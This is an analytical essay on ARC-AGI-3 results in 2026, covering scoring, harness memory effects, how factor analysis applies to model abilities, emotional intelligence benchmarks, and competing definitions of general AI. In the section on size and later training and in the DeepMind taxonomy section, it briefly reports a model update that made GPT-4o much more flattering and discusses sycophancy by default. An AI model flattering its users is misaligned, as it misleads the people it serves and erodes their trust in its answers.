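$$\frac{1 + 2 + 3 + (4 \times 0.64)}{21} = \frac{8.56}{21} \approx 41\%$$

Faster play could raise this score only to 10/21, or about 48%, because a second cap limits each game's score to the weighted share of levels completed. The overall score is the average across games.

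The first level of each game counts for little in the score because a player can pass it by luck. In one public game, ls20, random key presses have a 1 in 355 chance of completing the first level. With this weighting, a model that matched people on the first level of every six-level game and then got stuck would score almost 5%.

### The human baseline

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes the tests behind the baseline. Members of the public came to a centre in San Francisco for 90-minute sessions, without knowing that the games had anything to do with AI. They had one attempt at each game and received about $130, plus $5 for each game they finished. Most games had about ten players, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level.

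ARC Prize sets the baseline for each level at the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it, using the higher of the two middle numbers if the number of people is even. It originally used the second-best player's number, but changed this in April because one player's lucky early choice could set a standard that good reasoning alone would not reach.

ARC Prize's frequent claim that people can solve 100% of the games is true in the sense that at least two people finished each one. Individual players did much worse, finishing 145 of 342 attempts (42%) on the 25 public games. All ten people who tried r11l finished it, compared with two of the twelve who tried sp80. OpenAI later estimated from the game logs that the average tester would have scored 48%.

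momom2, an online commenter, called the contrast between 100% for people and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize had chosen its measure to get the result it wanted. There is something in this. The human 100% combines the successes of different people on different games, while a model has to manage all of them itself. But selecting games that people can finish is reasonable in a test meant to find what people can do and machines can't, and the models' early scores were also far below the average tester's. The commenter's other complaint, that the caps hide superhuman play, became more important later in the year.

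### Three kinds of mistake

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score in the technical report, 0.50%. In May, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. To explain the newer models' scores, ARC Prize examined 160 of their runs on the public games. Its researchers wrote a correct strategy for each game, had coding agents compare it with the model's reasoning, and checked the findings by hand. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes three common mistakes.

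Most often, a model identified what an action did but not how it fitted into the game. In cd82, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to reproduce a picture in the top left corner. Opus had identified the key that turned the container by its fourth step and had observed another key applying the paint by its sixth. It never combined the two facts into a plan, and scored zero.

Models also mistook the games for ones they knew, including Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and Pong. GPT-5.5 took ls20, a game about key combinations, for Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Each such mistake led the model to waste actions testing another game's rules. In Gentner's terms, it had matched objects that looked alike instead of the relations between them.

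As with the grid puzzles, a model sometimes completed a level using a wrong rule. Opus finished the first level of ka59 in 37 actions on the false assumption that a click teleported its character. That level was easy enough that the mistake didn't matter. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but Opus kept clicking on targets and never recovered.

Opus tended to settle quickly on a wrong theory and act on it, while GPT-5.5 was more likely to mention the right idea but less likely to use it. For example, in the game ar25, where the player moves shapes and mirror lines until the reflections match a target, GPT-5.5 noticed the mirror effect but then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

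### From 8% to 100% in four months

Scores then rose faster than on either earlier ARC benchmark. The table shows commercial models' scores on the 55 hidden games with the two harnesses ARC Prize now uses. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the standard harness carries forward notes the model selects. The other, the provider adapter, preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations.

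| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The last three scores for the standard harness come from Faisal's news report on the December contest results. ARC Prize lists 97.7% for Fable 5.2 without naming the harness, but the score is so far above 81.2% that it almost certainly comes from the adapter.

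ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra invented a compact shorthand for each game and used it in its notes. In s5i5, a game with coloured mechanisms that grow and shrink, it wrote the plan "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". The first number in each step identifies a colour and the second gives a length. Another note recorded which cell to click for each operation. In wa30, Astra noted the turn number, the player's coordinates, the direction the player faced, and that the player was carrying nothing. ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models, but Astra's were more precise and contained more information.

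A player with notes like these doesn't have to rediscover the rules on each turn, and can check a long plan before acting. GPT-5.5, by contrast, named the mirror rule in ar25 but never turned it into something it could use. In a separate test where Astra could also run code, it wrote small programs for each game. For tu93, a maze with guards, it started with a program for finding routes, added others for combat and moving patrols, and wrote one more to check its predictions against what happened.

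With the provider adapter, Astra at its highest reasoning setting used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected AI to still need more exploration than people even after it could finish the games. Once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person or better. Most of this advantage doesn't show in the score because no game can count for more than 100%, as momom2 had complained.

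Astra was still much more expensive than a person. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried, before bonuses.

The technical report warned that developers could raise scores by training models on large numbers of similar games, as with the grid puzzles. ARC Prize does not call Astra general AI. Unlike most jobs, the games have fixed rules and a definite end, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result.

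### What a model is allowed to remember

The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% is part of an argument that began in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. That score puzzled OpenAI because the model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to the harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after each move. Sol could still see its past moves and its brief notes about them, but without the reasoning behind them it had to work out the game again each time.

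The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the conversation could hold only about 42 frames. Some levels take a person 50 actions, and a single action can produce several frames, so Sol could lose the beginning of a level before reaching the end.

OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the model's reasoning and, instead of dropping old messages, used compaction, in which the model continues from a summary of the earlier conversation. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. It thought less before each move because it could remember what it had already worked out. This also makes ARC Prize's diagnosis of GPT-5.5 less certain, because a model that cannot see its earlier reasoning might well keep reconsidering which game it is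 playing.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares that 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, but Opus earned its score on the harder hidden games. According to the article, Chollet responded that he objected to harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that any customer can use, provided that developers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize adopted the provider adapter along these lines in September and now publishes both scores.

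The headline of a news article by Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the 99.9% score to the harness. The harness clearly mattered, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because Sol had much the same kind of memory in OpenAI's test and scored 38.3% on easier games.

Astra's scores at different reasoning settings also complicate the story.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
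|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The adapter raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7% even with reasoning set to "none", when there should have been little or no private reasoning for it to preserve. Much of the benefit therefore probably comes from a better record of earlier moves. Extra reasoning made almost no difference when Astra had that record, but Astra needed a lot of reasoning to do even moderately well without it.

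Whether memory should count as part of the ability being tested depends on the test's purpose. ARC Prize defends the standard harness by arguing that it treats all models alike and that a future general AI should be able to win with only its own notes. Deciding what to write down is also a skill, and it requires some idea of what matters in the game. Fable 5.2's score of 81.2% suggests that a model can do well with good notes.

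However, the people who set the baseline remembered their reasoning from one move to the next. A model using the standard harness loses its reasoning after every move and has to rely on a written record. If a person played badly under those conditions, few would blame their abstract reasoning. Psychologists treat working memory and fluid reasoning as separate broad abilities, though most reasoning tests use both. The adapter score is therefore the better guide to whether a model can discover unfamiliar rules. The standard score measures both that ability and note-taking, which may matter more in long jobs where memory is a limit.

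### Harnesses built for the games

Chollet's objection to custom harnesses comes from tests run before the release. ARC Prize had researchers build harnesses using three public games, then tested the harnesses on the whole public set, most of which the researchers had not seen. One harness, from Duke University, let the model run code to search the record of its earlier moves. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87, but the model scored 0% on another game, bp35, with or without the harness.

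*ARC-AGI-3* concludes from this that models can read the frames well enough to play, and that success with a specially built harness doesn't carry over to unseen games. The 97.1% supports the first conclusion, at least for that game. The example is odd evidence for the second, because the harness did carry over to tr87, which was not one of the three games the researchers had worked with, though it didn't carry over to bp35.

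A likely reason for the difference is that searching old moves helps a model that has seen the important evidence but lost track of it, not one that never makes an informative move. Only two of 14 people finished bp35, but the ten best players all completed at least six of its nine levels, so beginners could make progress in it.

*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues instead that perception limits agents on these games more than planning does. Its agent is built on an open model, so both views could be right if weaker models have more trouble reading the grid. The paper also lists results for existing systems, including AVO from the chipmaker NVIDIA, and notes that some of these results are developers' own scores on public games.

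Such scores became very high during 2026. Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe a harness called Schema in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. The model writes the game's rules as a program, checks the program against everything that has happened so far, and corrects it. It plans by trying out moves in the program before making them in the game. In ar25, the program would need to predict where each reflection will land when a mirror line moves. If a reflection lands somewhere else, the rule is wrong, and the model can correct it before basing a long plan on it.

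Schema scored 99% with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and 95% with GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers reran games that scored below 80 with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result. In the later paper *Schema* (2026), ordinary coding tools with Fable 5 and Sol at maximum effort finished 14 and 15 of the 25 public games, while Schema finished all 25. In another test, removing any one of several components cut Schema's score from 72.9% to between 52.4% and 62.3%. An agent in *Memento 3* (2026) also finished every public game, using 7,518 actions compared with a human baseline of 17,135.

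ARC Prize leaves public-game scores off its official leaderboard because developers can study those games while building a harness. To demonstrate the problem, it released a harness that scores 100% on them by replaying people's moves. The Schema and *Memento 3* results are therefore weak evidence about unfamiliar games, though they show that writing down a rule in a testable form helps. The technical report predicted that the best general ideas from harnesses would end up inside the models, as happened with step-by-step reasoning. Astra's shorthand and its habit of writing game programs seem to be an example.

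### Smaller models and an open-source agent

A model can do well on ARC-AGI-2 and still do badly on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, released in November, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did only slightly better on ARC-AGI-2, with 83.9%, but scored 72.4% on ARC-AGI-3. The October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 and 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3.

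Part of the gap may come from the harness, which the list does not identify. The scoring rule also widens the gap by heavily penalizing extra actions. A model that finished every level but took four times as many actions as a human would score only about 6%. But the tasks also differ. In a game, a model has to gather its own evidence instead of receiving demonstrations, and a wrong idea on the first level can ruin its play on all the later ones. Developers have also had longer to train models on puzzles in the older format.

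A smaller model that scores low may still have the reasoning to play. Frieder's contest system also had a version for the games, which used the same open Qwen model on a single, more powerful graphics processor. It took up to nine hours and scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard.

The agent first guesses a rule, then tests it with a short batch of actions. In ft09, for example, it might suspect that clicking a tile changes its colour, click two or three tiles, and compare the frames before and after. If the guess is right, it adds the rule to a file of confirmed rules. If not, it records the guess as ruled out so that it doesn't waste actions testing it again. It also saves any useful code, such as a script that finds the patterned tiles and lists their neighbours.

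The files remain when the conversation becomes too long for the model to hold. The agent can start a new conversation with what it already knows, and start the next level with the rules and scripts from the last one. In effect, the files do for a small open model what the provider adapter does for Astra. The record of failed guesses also directly addresses a problem with GPT-5.5, which kept reopening questions.

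Frieder did not train the model on the test games. After six hours, however, one submission switched to weights that had been trained further by reinforcement learning on earlier runs of the agent.

Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track of ARC Prize 2026 with 72.56%, ahead of Yi-Chia Chen, the ARC-AGI-2 winner. Faisal reports that no one won the $700,000 grand prize for the games. The winning score is slightly higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3% with the standard harness, but contest entrants could build software specifically for these games and ran it on a different hidden set. Alexis Fox and colleagues won first prize for a paper on an approach that gives a model the full history of what it saw and did and lets it search that history with code. Fox had also worked on the Duke harness that scored 97.1% on one game and 0% on another.

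## Whether the two abilities improve along with general capability

ARC-AGI-3 scores rose sharply during 2026, and models from the same developers also got better at mathematics, programming and many other tasks. An ability that improves whenever models improve probably doesn't need a separate breakthrough, but one that lags behind might. Researchers investigate this by checking whether scores on different tests rise and fall together, a method psychologists developed to study people.

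### Emotional intelligence and reasoning in people

People who reason well also tend to do better on tests of emotional intelligence, but the link is moderate. A 2019 meta-analysis by Olderbak and colleagues combined 352 results from 15,333 people. Understanding emotions correlated at 0.43 with fluid reasoning and crystallised knowledge taken together. The correlation was 0.20 for perceiving emotions, 0.20 for managing them and 0.19 for using them.

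With a correlation of 0.43, one score accounts for about 18% of the differences in the other (0.43 squared). If scores follow a bell curve, about 64% of the people in the top half on reasoning and knowledge would also be in the top half on understanding emotions, compared with 56% for a correlation of 0.20 and 50% for no correlation. Many people are therefore good at one and poor at the other.

Each branch of emotional intelligence correlated about as strongly with fluid reasoning as with crystallised knowledge. If understanding emotions were abstract reasoning applied to feelings, we would expect a closer link with fluid reasoning. The result is only weak evidence against this idea, because fluid reasoning and knowledge also correlate with each other. *Emotional Intelligence Is A Second-Stratum Factor Of Intelligence* (MacCann, Joseph and colleagues, 2014) had already placed emotional intelligence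 at the same level as fluid reasoning in the hierarchy of abilities.

### How factor analysis works

To study many tests at once, psychologists use factor analysis. Suppose that five models take four tests. The scores in this table are invented.

| Model | General knowledge | Mathematics | Questions about emotions | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 35 | 45 | 65 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
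| C | 60 | 55 | 65 | 70 |
| D | 70 | 75 | 70 | 75 |
| E | 80 | 85 | 80 | 50 |

Scores in the first three columns rise together, with correlations between 0.95 and 0.99. The conversation scores are almost unrelated to the others (−0.11 to 0.01). Factor analysis looks for a small number of hidden scores, called factors, that would reproduce these correlations. One factor would account for the correlations among the first three tests. A test's loading measures how closely it follows a factor. The first three tests would have loadings near 1 on this factor, and conversation would have a loading near 0.

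This single factor would account for about 74% of the variation in the whole table but would be useless for predicting how well a model converses. A large general factor can therefore exist alongside an unrelated ability, especially if only one test measures that ability. If no test measures it, factor analysis cannot detect it.

### One factor or several

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 early models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling (skill at predicting text). A task with abstract symbols loaded on the reasoning factor (0.74), as did school mathematics problems (0.96). The task closest to an emotion test, sorting film reviews into favourable and unfavourable, loaded on comprehension (0.84) and slightly negatively on reasoning (−0.33).

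A larger study, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023), found a stronger general factor across 591 models and 12 tests. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. The general factor accounted for 66% of the variation, compared with 40% to 50% in people. Ilić and Gignac had expected four broad abilities beneath it, as in the human hierarchy, but found only one, which combined knowledge and reading. Fluid reasoning did not appear as a separate ability, but the study tested it only with two sets of mathematics problems and a test of common sense about everyday scenes, and used nothing like Raven's matrices.

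Results from 2026 are similar. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten standard benchmarks. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 96 configurations from July 2026, each a model at a particular reasoning setting. The twelve benchmarks again supported only one factor under the rule Zhu had chosen in advance. But the number of factors depends partly on the rule. Zhu cites a study by Maimon and colleagues that used a more lenient one and found eight factors in 60 models and 44 benchmarks.

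In a more practical test, Zhu hid one of four work-related benchmarks and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. A model's average on those eleven accounted for 77% of the variation in the hidden scores. Using three factors raised this to 81%, but the average did better with another family of prediction methods. An average score is therefore a good guide to most of what these benchmarks measure. Of the four work-related benchmarks, τ²-Bench, which tests agents in conversation with a user, fitted this pattern least well. This could be because conversation is a partly separate skill, but Zhu's estimate for τ²-Bench is very uncertain.

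The benchmarks used by Zhu and by Ilić and Gignac do not include ARC-AGI or a conversation with an upset person, so these studies cannot show precisely how closely either ability is related to general capability. The best evidence that abstract reasoning improves with general capability is that ARC-AGI scores have risen since 2024 along with almost all other benchmark scores. However, some smaller models do well on ARC-AGI-2 and badly on ARC-AGI-3.

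### What the first EQ-Bench measured

The first version of EQ-Bench, a test of emotional intelligence released in December 2023, had 60 questions in which a model read a dialogue and estimated how strongly a character felt certain emotions. "EQ-Bench: An Emotional Intelligence Benchmark for Large Language Models" reports that scores on the test correlated at 0.97 with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in dozens of subjects, and suggests that both tests may capture similar aspects of "broad intelligence".

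On the bell-curve assumption used earlier, about 92% of the models in the top half on MMLU would also be in the top half on EQ-Bench, compared with 64% for people. EQ-Bench's questions about emotions ranked the models of 2023 almost exactly as MMLU, a general exam, did. The questions may still have measured understanding of emotions, but if so, the models gained that understanding along with everything else they learned. An EQ-Bench score added very little to what a developer already knew from MMLU.

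The correlation is so high partly because the models varied so widely. For models whose MMLU scores were a quarter as spread out, the standard formula for a narrowed range would give a correlation of about 0.71. A general score is therefore much more useful for comparing a weak model with a strong one than for choosing between two leading ones.

### Size and later training

Conversational skill does not follow the same pattern. In FACET, nine strong models' rankings in conversation were not clearly related to their rankings on questions with an answer key. This is probably because developers train models differently after the models have learned to predict text. OpenAI's April 2025 update, for example, made GPT-4o much more flattering without replacing it with a larger model.

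Later training also seems to affect scores on written tests. *Emotional Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2023) used a test of emotional understanding on which the average person scores 100. DaVinci, a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, scored 87, higher than only 18% of people. Alpaca and Vicuna, much smaller models trained to follow instructions, scored 104 and 105. Their higher scores may not be due only to that training, because both were built on Meta's LLaMA, which was newer than GPT-3 and trained on more text.

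In Burnell and colleagues' data, model size correlated positively with all three factors. Training to follow instructions correlated at 0.44 with reasoning but −0.50 with language modelling, so the same change can improve one ability while harming another. The benefits of this training also seemed to depend on model size. On the reasoning factor, the largest GPT-3 model scored −0.02 and its instruction-trained successor scored 3.58, though OpenAI also made other changes. The smallest GPT-3 model scored −0.57 and its successor −0.54.

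None of these studies scored conversations while varying model size and later training separately. The main evidence that later training matters more for conversation is the large differences between FACET's models, all of which were big and capable, and how much a single update changed GPT-4o. A model probably still needs to be a certain size, since a small one may not understand the situation well enough for any style of reply to help.

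### A shared ability or shared tests

One explanation for the high correlations is that the tests draw on a shared ability. For example, keeping track of who knows what in a story can help with both a question about jealousy and a logic puzzle. Sahin and colleagues found that a model handles false beliefs with the same general mechanisms it uses for outdated photographs, which supports this explanation, at least for one part of social understanding.

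The other explanation is that models learn from much the same internet text and take tests in much the same form. *Affective Computing in the Era of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that GPT-4 generated the dialogues in EQ-Bench. Some open models of the time, including Vicuna, had trained on conversations with ChatGPT, so they would have learned ChatGPT's writing style. This training could have raised their scores on both EQ-Bench and general tests.

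The tests' length and difficulty also affect the correlations. Models don't get tired, so researchers can give them hundreds of questions and get very consistent scores, which allows higher correlations. When Ilić and Gignac looked only at their six shortest tests, the average correlation fell from 0.73 to 0.63. That is still above the human figure, so length explains only part of the difference.

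The lowest correlation in their data, 0.35, was between scores on two tests of elementary mathematics from the same benchmark, while European history correlated at 0.79 with the test about everyday scenes. The two mathematics tests probably measure abilities at least as closely related as history and common sense. Luck probably hid most of what they had in common, because they had only 51 and 41 questions and the average model scored about 32%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

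A better way to separate the two explanations is to keep the subject the same and change the form of the test. FACET did this by moving from questions about emotions to conversations about them, and the link with general capability disappeared. *SimpleToM* made an even smaller change, yet models that recognised what a character knew often failed to predict what the character would do. A shared ability may well explain why models that know more in general also know more about emotions, but it does not ensure that they use this knowledge when the task no longer looks like an exam.

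### Why models are not like a sample of people

Many language models are near copies of one another, unlike the people psychologists usually study, who grew up separately. Ilić and Gignac began with 3,862 models and dropped 85% of them, mostly because they were too similar to others. Zhu's 96 configurations came from 89 distinct models.

Models also vary widely in size. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the general factor in model scores largely reflects size, which has no counterpart in studies of people. Larger models tend to do better at almost everything, so tests that have little else in common will still correlate. Similarly, shoe size correlates with vocabulary among pupils aged 5 to 15 because both increase with age, even though neither affects the other.

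Release date has a similar effect, because developers design each model to beat earlier ones, often on the same benchmarks. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that one factor explained 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks, and 77% after removing the trend over time. In Zhu's data, a similar adjustment cut the general factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the margin of error was wide enough to include no drop. Removing the trend also removes some real progress, because developers have found better methods over time.

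The pattern can also change when developers change their methods. Krakauer found that the general factor across four benchmarks explained 92% of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among four models released after reasoning models appeared. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are far too few to establish a trend.

Krakauer looked for specialised abilities by subtracting the general factor from the scores on the five benchmarks. Most of the remaining correlations were negative, averaging −0.24. Krakauer took this as a sign that the general factor had been hiding specialisation. But when five tests count about equally towards a factor, each model's remaining scores must add up to roughly zero, which alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25. However, competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions still correlated positively, at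 0.59, which could reflect a reasoning ability that varies somewhat independently of general capability.

Correlations across models therefore partly reflect which abilities developers have chosen to improve together. Since 2024, developers have put great effort into training models on problems with checkable answers, which helps with mathematics, programming and ARC-AGI all at once. Conversational ability could lag simply because conversation offers few such problems, even if improving it requires no new discovery.

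## How much the definitions of general AI depend on each ability

A lag in conversation may or may not stop a system from counting as general AI, depending on who defines the term. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the CEO of the chipmaker NVIDIA, Jensen Huang, both said that general AI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that neither specified a definition, and that researchers have no generally accepted test.

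The same evidence can support opposite conclusions about whether current systems are general AI, depending on the definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) examined the claim that current systems are general AI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It checked the claim against five families of definitions, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The evidence supported the claim only under definitions based on task performance, and not under three other families, including those based on human intelligence tests and on efficient learning. Under economic definitions, the claim could not be settled without evidence that machines were replacing workers.

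### Ten equal domains

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues give the most detailed definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) based on intelligence tests. They define AGI as an AI that at least matches the range and quality of a well-educated adult's thinking. They chose ten domains based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll hierarchy, made each worth 10 points, and scored two OpenAI models.

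| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Most of the points for abstract reasoning come under on-the-spot reasoning, where induction (finding the rule behind something) is worth 4 points, deduction 2, theory of mind 2, planning 1 and adaptation 1. The adaptation test is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, on which Damasio's patient E.V.R. scored perfectly and GPT-5 scored zero. Counting induction, deduction and adaptation, abstract reasoning is worth 7 points out of 100. GPT-5 earned 4 of them, including only half the points for induction. Visual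 puzzles such as mental rotation are worth another 2 points, and GPT-5 earned neither.

Emotional intelligence has no domain of its own, probably because it was not on the list that the domains came from. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) traces the ten domains to 16 broad human abilities listed by the psychologist Kevin McGrew, one of Hendrycks's co-authors, from which the team dropped six physical or sensory ones.

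Hendrycks and colleagues instead say that several domains cover interpersonal skills. Theory of mind is worth 2 points, cognitive empathy is part of commonsense knowledge (2 points), and recognising emotion in faces is part of visual perception (4 points). One of the speed tests, worth 1 point, includes picking out the angriest voice. A system that lost only these nine points would score 91%, and most of the nine are for other skills, such as describing pictures. The list doesn't cover managing emotions, so a system could score 100% and still be bad at comforting people.

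Even an ability with a low weight is required, because only a score of 100% counts as general AI. A system that failed just the theory-of-mind questions would score 98% and not qualify. But those questions may be too easy. The paper's example uses the *SimpleToM* story about mouldy crisps but includes only the question of whether Mary is aware of the mould. GPT-5 got full marks for theory of mind, although in *SimpleToM* it often failed to predict what the characters would do.

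The scores are also out of date. OpenAI has released many models since GPT-5, but in August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. The strongest models would very likely get a higher mark for reasoning now. Hendrycks and colleagues give ARC-AGI as an example of what that domain measures, and these models score far higher on it than GPT-5 did. Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 games suggest better adaptation too, since players have to infer unstated rules from feedback. The mark for long-term memory storage is harder to predict, because it would depend on whether the scorer lets a model keep notes.

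### DeepMind's ten faculties

Social ability is more prominent in a taxonomy from Google DeepMind. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides general intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

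Abstract reasoning falls under three abilities. Reasoning includes inductive and analogical reasoning, problem solving includes fluid reasoning, and learning includes forming new concepts. Social cognition consists of reading faces, voices and body language; theory of mind, which explicitly includes other people's emotions; and social skills such as cooperation, negotiation and persuasion. Social cognition therefore covers perceiving and understanding emotions and part of managing them in others, but not managing one's own emotions or using them to help thinking.

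The taxonomy does not weight the faculties or combine them into a total score. Burnell and colleagues propose giving the same private tests to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then reporting the share of people each system beats on each faculty. They consider a clear weakness in any one faculty enough to show that a system lacks human generality, so excellent reasoning could not make up for poor social cognition. However, they published no scores for real systems, and they list social cognition among the areas where good tests are scarcest.

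Scoring above the human median on all ten faculties may be a stricter standard than it looks. Burnell and colleagues say that a system that did this would match at least half of the people in the sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but few people are above the median on all of them. If scores followed a bell curve and every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5, roughly the average for human ability tests, only one person in 11 would be.

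In another respect, the standard is lenient. Burnell and colleagues separate what a system can do from what it tends to do, and leave its tendencies, including how it deals with people, to other tests. Sycophancy is largely a tendency, so a chatbot that flatters its users by default but gives honest support when instructed to could do well on social cognition.

### Definitions by economic work

OpenAI defines general AI by results, as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Kagi News, *OpenAI AGI claim intensifies AI safety debate*, 2026). The definition mentions neither abstract reasoning nor emotional intelligence, so each counts only to the extent that economically valuable work depends on it.

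A definition that requires a system to outperform people at "most" valuable work allows large gaps. Suppose 30% of valuable work depends on handling people's emotions, and a system fails at all of it. The system would still qualify if it outperformed people at 72% of the remaining work, because 72% of 70% is just over half. A system that fails at abstract reasoning could also qualify, if enough of the world's work is routine.

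The result also depends on whether work is measured by wages or by whole jobs. Measuring by wages gives little weight to poorly paid care work and none to the comfort people get from friends and parents, which is unpaid. Emotional skill could count for much more if the measure is whole jobs, because a system that kept perfect records and never got a dose wrong would still fail at nursing if it could not calm a frightened patient.

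Some economic definitions are stricter. Aguilera Briones describes surveys that asked experts when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. If any task needs emotional skill, a system without that skill does not meet this standard. Hendrycks and colleagues call a system that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people "Replacement AI", and they distinguish it from general AI.

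They also mention a report that OpenAI and Microsoft had treated general AI as a system able to generate $100 billion in profit. They argue that profit is a poor measure of generality, since the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent. The two companies once tied parts of their contract to the arrival of general AI. According to Huxiu's *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* (2026), an October 2025 version left a panel of experts to decide whether general AI had arrived, and a finding that it had would have ended OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft. In April 2026 the companies replaced that condition with a fixed date.

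Definitions based on mental abilities and definitions based on work can both be useful. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) treats them as complementary, with the first covering what a system can think and the second what it can reliably do. Its own scale is of the second kind and includes social coordination and economic output.

### How an average can hide a fatal gap

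Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their total can mislead. A system that scored 90% overall but zero on long-term memory storage would have a form of amnesia, which would severely limit what it could do. They therefore recommend reporting all ten scores. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes changing the average itself, using a formula known as the generalised mean:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

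Here $n$ is the number of domains and $s_i$ is the score in each. The exponent $p$ controls how far a strength can make up for a weakness. When $p$ is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As $p$ approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which is the $n$th root of all the scores multiplied together. For GPT-5, that is:

$$(9 \times 10 \times 10 \times 7 \times 4 \times 0 \times 4 \times 4 \times 6 \times 3)^{1/10} = 0$$

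One zero makes the whole product zero. The table shows what happens to GPT-5's result, as a percentage, if a single domain improves.

| Change to GPT-5's scores | Ordinary average ($p = 1$) | $p = 0.5$ | Geometric mean ($p = 0$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 49% | 0% |
| Reasoning rises from 7 to 10 | 60% | 51% | 0% |
| Memory storage rises from 0 to 1 | 58% | 54% | 49% |
| Memory storage rises from 0 to 3 | 60% | 57% | 54% |

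Either perfect reasoning or a modest improvement in memory storage would add three points to the ordinary average. But better reasoning can't raise the geometric mean while the memory storage score is zero, so memory storage acts as a bottleneck.

But the geometric mean assumes that memory storage is a bottleneck, so its result isn't evidence that it is one. People found many uses for GPT-5 despite its zero for memory storage, so a total of zero poorly describes what it could do. Fourati agrees that such strict versions penalize uneven progress too harshly, and suggests averaging the results for all values of $p$ from −1 to 1. This gives GPT-5 24% and GPT-4 7%.

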